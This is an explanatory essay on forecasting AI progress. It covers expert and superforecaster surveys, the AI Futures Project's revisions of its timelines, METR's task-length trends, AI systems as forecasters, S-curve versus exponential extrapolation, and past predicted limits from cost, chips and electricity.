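The panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming test, proved much too low within weeks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15. Earlier models had solved only one problem each, but three different ones between them. A gain of two problems over that combined total is weaker evidence of a sudden leap than the percentages suggest.

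In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the increase that the panel had expected over eight months took less than three weeks.

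Panelists have revised their views slightly. A group of 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in 2025 and again in 2026, on a scale that ranks technologies from 1 to 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it came, expected it in 2050. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor, and most of the panel must agree that it exists.

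One of LEAP's best-known numbers, 23% for rapid AI progress by 2030, was misinterpreted as a probability. The question asked panelists to predict how the panel itself would later judge the pace of progress, so 23% was the share of votes they expected "rapid" to receive. News reports such as Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* repeated that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers objected in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

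### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research and then rapidly becomes superintelligent. The group has since published its revisions and the reasons for them, so readers can follow how its members changed their minds.

In April 2025, 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely single year, but his median had already moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. His co-authors' medians were later. The most likely year can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes some newspapers for later comparing the old most likely year with a new median and announcing a long delay.

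The table tracks forecasts by Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. An automated coder is an AI good enough to replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher would make the developer's human researchers obsolete as well. The project defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
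|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

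The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) uses the leading developer's projected computing power and number of human researchers to calculate how fast methods will improve, and so how fast effective compute will grow. It then extends METR's time-horizon trend to the task length at which the forecaster judges that an AI could replace the coding staff.

The model also includes a feedback loop in which AI takes over more of the coding, which speeds up research and leads to better AI. Faster coding helps only up to a point, because researchers must still wait for computing power to run experiments. The next stage therefore depends on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Some of the model's numbers come from data and others are guesses. Each forecaster enters their own numbers, runs many simulations to get a range of dates, and adjusts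 the result by judgment.

The December model predicted full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the model published with *AI 2027*, mostly because of corrections to the model rather than news about AI. With Lifland's median settings, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would help research before coding is fully automated. The old estimate was too high because the model left out diminishing returns to research and a bug exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need added about another. Changes to other settings added the last year.

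By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland were instead moving their forecasts earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained that METR's task lengths were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the length of tasks he thought an automated coder would need to handle, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

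The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed the forecasting method more than the dates. It added two alternatives to task length for predicting when coding would be automated, revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers). For the simplest version of the uplift forecast, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

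All three methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. It probably should not have reassured them much, because they had guessed the settings for all three and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Three months later they changed their forecasts sharply.

### The acceleration the model did not expect

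In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale). In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had implied less than a 4% chance of a factor that high by November.

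Much of the reason is that, in the model, AI must speed up employees' work by far more than a factor of 1.7 to speed up overall progress by 1.7. Suppose, for illustration, that progress is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of computing power. With the same computing power, AI would then have to multiply effective labor by 1.7², or about 2.9. Kokotajlo thought in August that AI was only doubling the speed of coding, which is one part of research. In most of his simulations, large gains came around the time an automated coder arrived, and he gave only about a 10% chance that one would arrive before January 2027.

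He had also expected the underlying trends to slow. In December 2025, he suspected that the recent speedup came from developers rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which they could not keep doing at the same pace once it took up most of their training compute.

Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the miss, some involving wrong settings and others a wrong structure, but could not settle on one. Experts and superforecasters in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) also thought such an acceleration unlikely. Even assuming that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects, they gave median probabilities of 20.5% and 18% for a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute.

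After METR's report, the group ran several new calculations. Keeping only the simulations that matched the factor of 1.7 gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Extending recent gains in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. All its members now think this milestone will probably come in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

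### Responsiveness or overreaction

Good forecasters revise often when evidence keeps arriving, though moving a predicted date later one year, earlier the next and then much earlier again can make a group look like it is following the news. They should avoid revisions they could have predicted. Someone who puts an event at 40% and expects next month's evidence to raise that to 60% should already be close to 60%.

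Forecasters who expect their next update to go in a particular direction should make that update now. Kokotajlo broke this rule at least once. In December 2025 he wrote that he had private information pointing towards earlier dates and expected his next update to go in that direction, but he left his median unchanged. His next update did move it earlier.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the November revisions went in the right direction but should have come months earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying publicly that their research was speeding up, and he thinks nobody should have needed METR to confirm it. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. He argues that anyone who made a large update on METR's report had previously made a mistake. He also worries that some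 people are now going too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Naam's figures from inside OpenAI support the claim of overreaction more directly. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. If AI is this much weaker on real work than on benchmarks, forecasts that rely on benchmarks will predict advances too early.

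The project's grades for *AI 2027* have also shifted. In April 2026, the project estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts objected that this figure came mostly from benchmarks and data center construction, while the speedup of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. By August, the project's overall estimate was 70–90%. In November, if METR was right, the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. Research cannot have changed that much in so short a time, so much of the change must come from how hard the speedup is to measure. METR would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic's total acceleration.

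Other forecasters changed direction in similar ways. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, estimated a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029. He lowered it to 15% in Redwood's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). In 2026 he moved back towards earlier dates after several new models beat his expectations, as he explains in Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. Because these forecasters watch the same models and read one another's work, their agreement on a new direction is weaker evidence than agreement among people working separately.

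Looking only at the medians also makes the revisions seem more drastic. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so moving the median by two or three years is a modest change. On balance, the November revision looks like a late response to real evidence, and its size depends heavily on a single uncertain estimate.

### AI systems as forecasters

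AI systems now make forecasts, and some may be as good at it as the people who underestimated AI. Karger, Bastani and colleagues created ForecastBench to compare AI and human forecasters. It uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. Half of the score comes from questions that a program generates from data series such as share prices, and half from questions on prediction platforms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives the example of whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

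In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on that benchmark. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on the questions from prediction platforms.

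The evidence for parity is a statistical test that found no significant difference between AI and superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, so a result like this would be unremarkable if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, or if one were slightly better. The institute also had to estimate how superforecasters would have done on the newer questions, because it had last collected their predictions in 2024.

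In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, criticized the comparison. Its superforecasters had mostly worked alone in 2024 and seldom updated their answers, whereas they normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. The company also considered many of the questions too easy to answer from a database. It has an interest in the result, but anyone can check its objections. The institute also warns that its estimate for the superforecasters becomes less reliable with time.

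The most serious objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. They can see these prices on questions from prediction platforms, and the prices are already good forecasts. In earlier tests, GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it received. *The Copier Line* compared 527 entries on ForecastBench with the market prices and found that 437 were significantly less accurate than a program that simply repeated the price would have been.

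Good Judgment prefers a test by the Financial Times on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market was in the low 90s, and the AI fell below 90% before catching up. The superforecasters were right, but one decision is weak evidence that 100% was a better forecast than 92%, since the Brier scores differ by only 0.0064.

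Metaculus runs new contests between professional forecasters and AI systems instead of using the old human baseline, and it hides the professionals' answers from the AI systems. The professionals were still ahead in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026).

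## Extending a trend line: exponentials, S-curves and how long trends last

In the 2022 tournament, even the median of everyone's forecasts did not beat the simple rule that current trends continue. But that rule can't be used to predict when a trend will end, and nothing grows exponentially forever. Growth that meets a limit often follows an S-curve (a sigmoid, or logistic curve), which starts out like an exponential and gradually flattens. People who doubt that AI progress will last often argue that AI progress is on the lower half of such a curve.

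### Why early data cannot show the bend

The standard equation for an S-curve is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where N is the quantity, t is time, r is the growth rate when N is small, and K is the ceiling. Without the bracket, this is the equation for exponential growth. When N is 10% of the ceiling, the bracket equals 0.9, so the S-curve's growth rate is only 10% below the exponential's. The curve is steepest at half the ceiling, which is its inflection point.

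As an illustration, suppose AI's time horizon at first doubles every four months and has a ceiling of 100 hours.

| Months from the inflection point | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| −24 | 1.5 hours | 1.6 hours |
| −12 | 11 hours | 12.5 hours |
| −4 | 33 hours | 50 hours |
| 0 | 50 hours | 100 hours |
| +4 | 67 hours | 200 hours |
| +12 | 89 hours | 800 hours |

A year before the inflection point, the two curves differ by 11%, but METR's measurements are much less precise than that. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) explained that the choice of tasks alone often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. One measurement would therefore not be enough to reliably tell the curves apart, even at the inflection point. Several measurements together would do better, but fitting an exponential with a slightly slower growth rate could still hide part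 of the gap.

The height of the ceiling is harder still to estimate. On an S-curve, the ceiling equals the current level divided by the fractional shortfall from the original exponential. If the best model has a time horizon of 10 hours and is 20% below the exponential, the ceiling is 50 hours. If it is 5% below, the ceiling is 200 hours, and if it is exactly on the exponential, there is no sign of a ceiling. This is why METR does not fit S-curves to its data. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warns that when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data lead to "wildly different asymptotes".

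An online reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, shows this problem in the real data. It fitted ordinary exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth and a curve that levels off, and all four matched the data about equally well. The exponential would reach month-long tasks in September 2028 and one of the accelerating curves would reach them in November 2027, while the levelling-off curve almost never would. The four fits were still nearly equal after the author added METR's earlier results, which go back to GPT-2 in 2019.

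A trend line can also bend because equal steps on its scale are not equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown exponentially. But a model that improves at a constant rate would seem to speed up as it moved through the easier range and slow down afterwards.

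### The Wharton team's forecast

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani, a team based mainly at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, fitted a simple S-curve to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They used 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. The fitted curve had its inflection point on June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

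An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR estimates that GPT-5, released two months after the curve's inflection point, has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If the curve passed close to GPT-5, it was below that value at the inflection point, so its ceiling was below about four and a half hours.

They also built a more elaborate model that multiplies two S-curves, one for base capability, which comes mostly from pretraining, and one for reasoning. The model puts the inflection point for base capability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning on June 6, 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026 and then levels off.

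The simple S-curve failed almost immediately. METR had already published a result of about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 five days before the date on the paper. On February 20 it added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected estimate is 12 hours. The confidence interval is very wide, from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. But even 5 hours is above the ceiling the S-curve implied, as is METR's estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes when it left out all the publicly available tasks.

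An exponential that started from GPT-5 and doubled every seven months, METR's original pace, would also have been too low, giving about 4 hours for February 2026. The result therefore counts against an early levelling-off but doesn't show that the old exponential was right.

The two-part model took longer to test because it did not diverge from the exponential until July. By then METR's old tasks were too easy to measure the best models, and it had warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next round of results came in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The old and new task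 sets differ, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they show no sign of a plateau. These figures apply to work that a program can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026).

The simple curve failed partly because of how the team fitted it. They minimized squared errors in the time horizon itself, while METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon. A 10% error on a model with a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, or 144 when squared, while a 100% error on GPT-4's four-minute horizon is only 4 minutes, or 16 when squared. The latest few models therefore largely determined the curve. It had by far the lowest error on the data used to fit it, 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but it was the first to fail when the next models came out. Epoch AI's study of acceleration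 used a better test, comparing curves by how well they predicted data left out of the fit.

Ge and colleagues acknowledged most of these weaknesses, including that they had few models and more parameters than METR. They also called continued exponential growth plausible, and said they aimed to show that exponential forecasts were fragile. The conference version, *Position*, makes a stronger claim in its title, that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially. Both versions are hard to score because the team expected a plateau unless there were significant breakthroughs, but did not define a breakthrough. A defender could therefore attribute any later growth to one.

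### A rule for trends of unknown cause

A forecaster who doesn't know what drives a trend can still use its age to estimate how much longer it will last. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is T/(T + t). For example, a trend that has lasted six years has a 6/8, or 75%, chance of lasting at least two more.

The rule assumes that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend's total length is L, the fraction already over, T/L, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the trend to last at least t more years, L must be at least T + t, so T/L must be at most T/(T + t). The chance of that is T/(T + t).

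For a trend that has lasted six years, the rule gives a 50% chance of at least six more years, a 25% chance of at least 18 and a 10% chance of at least 54. The long tail makes the average remaining life infinite, so the popular version of the rule, that things last about as long again, is true only of the median. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* applies the rule to AI, dating the scaling era from 2019. After seven years of progress, the rule gives a 22% chance that the era ends within two more.

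The moment isn't random if something about the trend prompted the question. People ask whether AI progress is over when a model has just disappointed them, and they extrapolate progress most eagerly just after a record. The rule also applies only if the forecaster has no idea how long such things usually last. Applied to people, it would give a 90-year-old an even chance of reaching 180 and a six-year-old only an even chance of reaching 12.

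The answer also depends on the choice of trend. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. Progress of some kind has continued since 2019, which gives it a 78% chance of lasting two more years. The faster pace is only about three years old, so its chance is 60%.

Forecasters should use knowledge of the mechanism instead of the rule when they can identify a limit and tell how quickly the trend is approaching it. For example, an epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it can predict the slowdown before it appears in the case numbers.

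AI forecasters have only partial knowledge of this kind. Kokotajlo's argument that developers cannot keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace also appears in *METR Time Horizons*, which predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of computing power, developers can multiply its share by ten only twice. This is a much better argument than "all exponentials end" because anyone with the spending figures can check it. METR's November results show no slowdown yet. The prediction may be right about reinforcement learning but wrong about the overall trend if AI's own contribution to research has started to compensate.

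A forecaster with weaker knowledge can use the rule as a starting point and adjust from there. When a trend has lasted six years, the rule gives a 14% chance that it ends in the next year. The forecaster should lower that estimate if they know that developers have already paid for two more years of larger data centers, and raise it if they know that lenders are pulling out.

### Solar power, aircraft and processors

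Forecasters have often predicted too early that a trend would flatten. Astral Codex Ten describes a chart of solar power forecasts from successive editions of the World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency's annual report. Year after year, the forecasts showed new installations levelling off, but installations kept growing. The United Nations made a similar mistake about countries with falling birth rates, repeatedly projecting that the decline was about to slow.

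The airspeed record rose as engineers improved propeller aircraft until they neared the limits of the design, then moved to jets and improved those. The record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976, when a Lockheed SR-71 set it. Astral Codex Ten attributes the end of the trend partly to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop anything better. Faster flight was possible. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, had flown about twice as fast in 1967, but it did not qualify for the same record.

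Growth in processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second, stopped more abruptly. Intel's Pentium line went from 60 megahertz in 1993 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every two years. By 2024 the fastest desktop chips reached about 6 gigahertz, whereas ten more doublings would have brought them to around 3,900.

The age rule would have done badly at both turning points. Pilots had been setting official airspeed records for 70 years by 1976, so the rule gives a 97% chance of at least two more years of progress. Microprocessors had been getting faster for 33 years by 2004, so it gives 94%. But judging the rule only by trends chosen because they had stopped is unfair, because the probability it gives rises with a trend's age and is therefore always highest just before the trend ends.

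For processors, engineers had better information than the trend's age. A chip's power use rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. As transistors shrank, designers could lower the voltage, which let them raise the clock speed without producing more heat. By the early 2000s, transistors leaked too much current for designers to keep lowering the voltage at the old rate, and faster chips became too hot to cool cheaply. Solar power was not close to a comparable limit, and growing production kept making panels cheaper, which attracted more buyers.

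### Has every wall fallen?

People who expect AI progress to continue often argue that it has overcome every wall so far. This is some evidence for their view, but weaker than it sounds, partly because of how people compile lists of past walls.

Failed predictions of a limit are more memorable than correct ones, because a limit that holds soon looks like ordinary engineering. Few people now describe 2004 as the year processors hit a wall, for example. Suppose critics predict 100 limits, of which 60 fail and 40 hold. If people remember half the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they will recall 30 failures and 4 successes, and the failure rate will look like 88% instead of 60%. Astral Codex Ten's examples come from what it calls a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", so they show that people sometimes call a plateau too early, but not how often.

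Repeated predictions also inflate the count of failed ones. A critic who predicts the end of a trend every year for ten years, and is right only in the tenth, has been wrong 90% of the time, even though the trend did end. Anyone could have said in 2003 that every earlier limit on clock speed had been overcome, because that is true of any trend until it reaches a limit that holds.

Under the age rule, surviving a seventh year raises a trend's chance of lasting another two years from 75% to 78%, which gives a sense of how much one more fallen wall should count. Outlasting a specific, well-argued prediction that the trend would stop can count for more, because it is also evidence against the theory behind the prediction. Several walls that fell for the same reason, such as a large increase in spending, count for little more than one.

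A trend can also continue after the method that produced it stops improving. The airspeed record kept rising after propellers reached their limit because engineers switched to jets. Ge and colleagues interpret METR's chart similarly. In their view, reasoning kept the trend going as the gains from larger base models faded.

Exponential growth cannot continue with a fixed set of methods. Ge and colleagues analyzed the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. With five curves, the product at first grows at five times the rate of a single one. As each curve flattens and stops contributing, the growth rate falls roughly in a straight line, reaching zero by the last inflection point. To keep growth exponential, researchers have to keep finding new methods. Their past success is a reason to expect more, but it is evidence about researchers and their budgets, and only weak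 evidence about whether any particular method will keep working.

Whether a wall was overcome can depend on what people measure. When clock speeds stalled in 2004, chip designers put more processor cores on each chip instead. The density of components, the subject of Moore's law, kept rising, and that trend lasted more than 50 years in all, according to The Indian Express. The stall was a real limit for programmers whose software could use only one core, but it hardly mattered for training neural networks, which can easily be split across thousands of cores.

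## Predicted limits from cost, chips and electricity

Engineers could predict the end of rising clock speeds because they knew how much heat a faster chip would produce. People who predict that AI developers will run out of money, chips or electricity reason in a similar way. They extend a trend in training compute by a few years, work out what it would require, and argue that nobody could supply it.

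### Pesenti's budget limit

In July 2019, Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, said that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment, according to Slashdot's *AI Has a Compute Dependency Problem, Facebook VP Says*. In December he said that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold a year and had reached seven figures, as Knight (2019) reported in *Is AI development about to hit wall* for Wired. He said the cost would not reach nine or ten figures because nobody could afford that.

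The cost of a training run did reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of the most expensive run to date, which by July 2026 had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. These estimates include energy and the share of the chips' value that the run used up, but not the full price of the cluster. No run in the chart has reached $1 billion, though developers could now pay for one that did. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

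Pesenti was right that costs could not keep growing tenfold a year. At that rate, an experiment that cost $5 million in 2019 would have cost $50 trillion by 2026. Growth from $5 million to $500 million over the same period is about a doubling each year. Epoch AI puts the recent growth in training costs higher, at 3.5-fold a year, and Poleg's chart may be missing some expensive runs because it covers only models with cost estimates. Pesenti was wrong to treat 2019 research budgets as a ceiling, because developers have since found that they can sell access to the models they train.

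Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a public estimate. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 25 times GPT-4. Nvidia's H100 chip, the usual unit for comparing clusters, performs about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, a run of Grok 4's size would occupy about 145,000 H100s for 100 days and draw about 250 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. By December 2025, the largest data center could do more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size each month, according to Lee (2025), *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. That is equivalent to almost one run of Grok 4's size each month.

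### Thompson's calculation

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) argued that deep learning inherently requires a lot of compute. The argument started from the observation that neural networks work well when they have more parameters than training examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the number of examples, n. Training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, and therefore to n². In statistical theory, error falls at best as 1/√n, so halving the error takes at least four times the data and 4², or 16, times the compute. In general, cutting the error by a factor of k takes at least k^4 times the compute.

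They then measured the exponent in practice by comparing the compute and error rates of published models on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The exponent was about 9, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13.9. A cruder measure of compute, based on hardware and training time, gave about 14.

The best model at the time had an error rate of 11.5% and cost around $1 million to train. Reaching 5% means cutting the error by a factor of 2.3, so the cost of getting there depends heavily on the exponent.

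| Exponent | Where it comes from | Extra compute to reach 5% | Cost at 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Theoretical minimum | 2.3^4 = 28 times | $28 million |
| 9 | Fit to operations | 2.3^9 = 1,800 times | $1.8 billion |
| 14 | Fit to hardware and time | 2.3^14 = 116,000 times | $116 billion |

The published projection for a 5% error rate was 10^28 FLOP and $10^11, which matches the exponent of 14. Reaching 1% would cost $10^20. These figures come from what Thompson and colleagues called the more optimistic of two models. In the other, compute grows exponentially as error falls. That model fitted the data about as well, but its estimated cost for reaching 5% was $10^19. Because the two estimates differ by a factor of 100 million and the data don't clearly favor either model, neither is much use for predicting cost.

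The step from data to compute has held up well, since compute still grows with the square of the data under the Chinchilla rule. Improvement also still takes a lot of compute. By the Chinchilla fit, halving a language model's reducible loss takes about 100 times as much.

The assumption that prices and methods would stay as they were in 2020 proved wrong. If Grok 4 cost about $500 million, which fits the range in Poleg's chart, 10^28 FLOP would now cost about $10 billion instead of $100 billion. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. Six years at that rate would cut the cost by another factor of 100, to $100 million. They warned that this rate might not apply to the best models, but the chip time needed to train a top image classifier soon fell. The leading model in their paper had trained for six days on about 1,000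 of Google's TPU chips. By the start of 2022, the top image classifier needed two days on 512 TPUs, about a sixth of the chip time.

With the same discounts, reaching the 1% target would still cost hundreds of times the world's annual output. Nobody has tried to pay for it, and developers had shifted their largest models from images to language. Thompson and colleagues had also said that progress would require much more efficient methods, so the improvements partly support their forecast. But they expected the limits to constrain a range of applications soon, and developers instead made their methods cheaper while spending far more.

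### The trend that had to break

Lohn and Musser (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), asked in *AI and Compute* when growth in training compute would have to slow. OpenAI had found that the compute used to train the largest models doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. At Google's rental prices, a petaflop-day cost about $450, which put the cost of training GPT-3 at at least $1.65 million. If OpenAI's trend had continued, training the largest model would have taken a million petaflop-days, or about $450 million, by the end of 2021.

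Lohn and Musser projected that, if the trend continued, training the largest model would cost as much as the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson in May 2023 and more than the whole US GDP in June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, training would pass GDP only 11 months later. They also estimated that data centers received about 35 million AI chips a year. By December 2025, one model on the trend line would need every chip in every data center for three years, and even a tenfold error in the estimate would shift that date by only a year. They added that the largest models no longer fit on one chip, and that traffic between thousands of chips slows training.

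They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and it did. If the trend had continued, a training run in July 2025 would have required about 5.6 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly a thousand times the compute used to train Grok 4.

Lohn and Musser also concluded more broadly that future progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, and they advised governments to invest in talent instead of simply outspending rivals. The conclusion was mistaken, because fivefold growth a year is less than half the old rate but still a massive increase. They estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would cost over $2 billion, which they considered within a nation-state's budget. Training it would have taken about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly less than a private company used for Grok 4 three and a half years later.

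A later report, condensed in CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, described signs that demand for the largest models was slowing. Raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million had increased the share of AI-written programs that worked from about 65% to 75%, and extrapolating this trend gave only 90% for a trillion-dollar model. CSET acknowledged that the best result to date already exceeded the forecast's figures, because people had found better ways to use existing models. It also acknowledged that small gains might lead to valuable abilities and so justify the expense, which is closer to what happened.

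### Epoch AI's ceilings for 2030

By 2024 the question was how long the slower growth could last. In August of that year, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* assumed fourfold growth a year, which leads from about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to 2 × 10^29 in 2030. That would be 10,000 times GPT-4. The researchers estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow, and data had the widest range. The other three were:

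| Constraint | Largest possible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity, one campus | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Electricity, several sites together | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Signal delays | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" estimated the electricity needed for a 2030 training run by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. The paper projected that chips would become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic would save another factor of two, and runs would last three times as long. Together these would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1's, or 6 gigawatts. The paper also projected that US data centers would have about 30 gigawatts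 for AI by then, of which one company could devote about 26%, or 8 gigawatts, to a single run, leaving a thin margin of about 2 gigawatts.

The same run would need almost 20 million H100s or their equivalent. The two steps that limited production were making the fast memory AI chips use and packaging it with the processors. Epoch AI expected chip output to grow by 30–100% a year and the speed of new chips by 44% a year, so their combined computing power would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is within the forecast range.

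Signal delays limit training because a training program must finish one batch of text and update the parameters before it starts the next. Suppose data centers across the US exchange updates over an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber. If each update requires two trips around the loop, which take 110 milliseconds, a 300-day run has time for about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens per batch, the model could train on 1.4 × 10^16 tokens, enough for 6 × 10^31 FLOP under the Chinchilla rule. Delays between chips inside a cluster set the range in the table, because each layer of the network must wait for the one before it. But Epoch AI's *Data movement bottlenecks to large-scale model training* (2024) found that moving data between chips would start to limit training beyond 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the 2030 target, and that developers might reach that scale in about three years.

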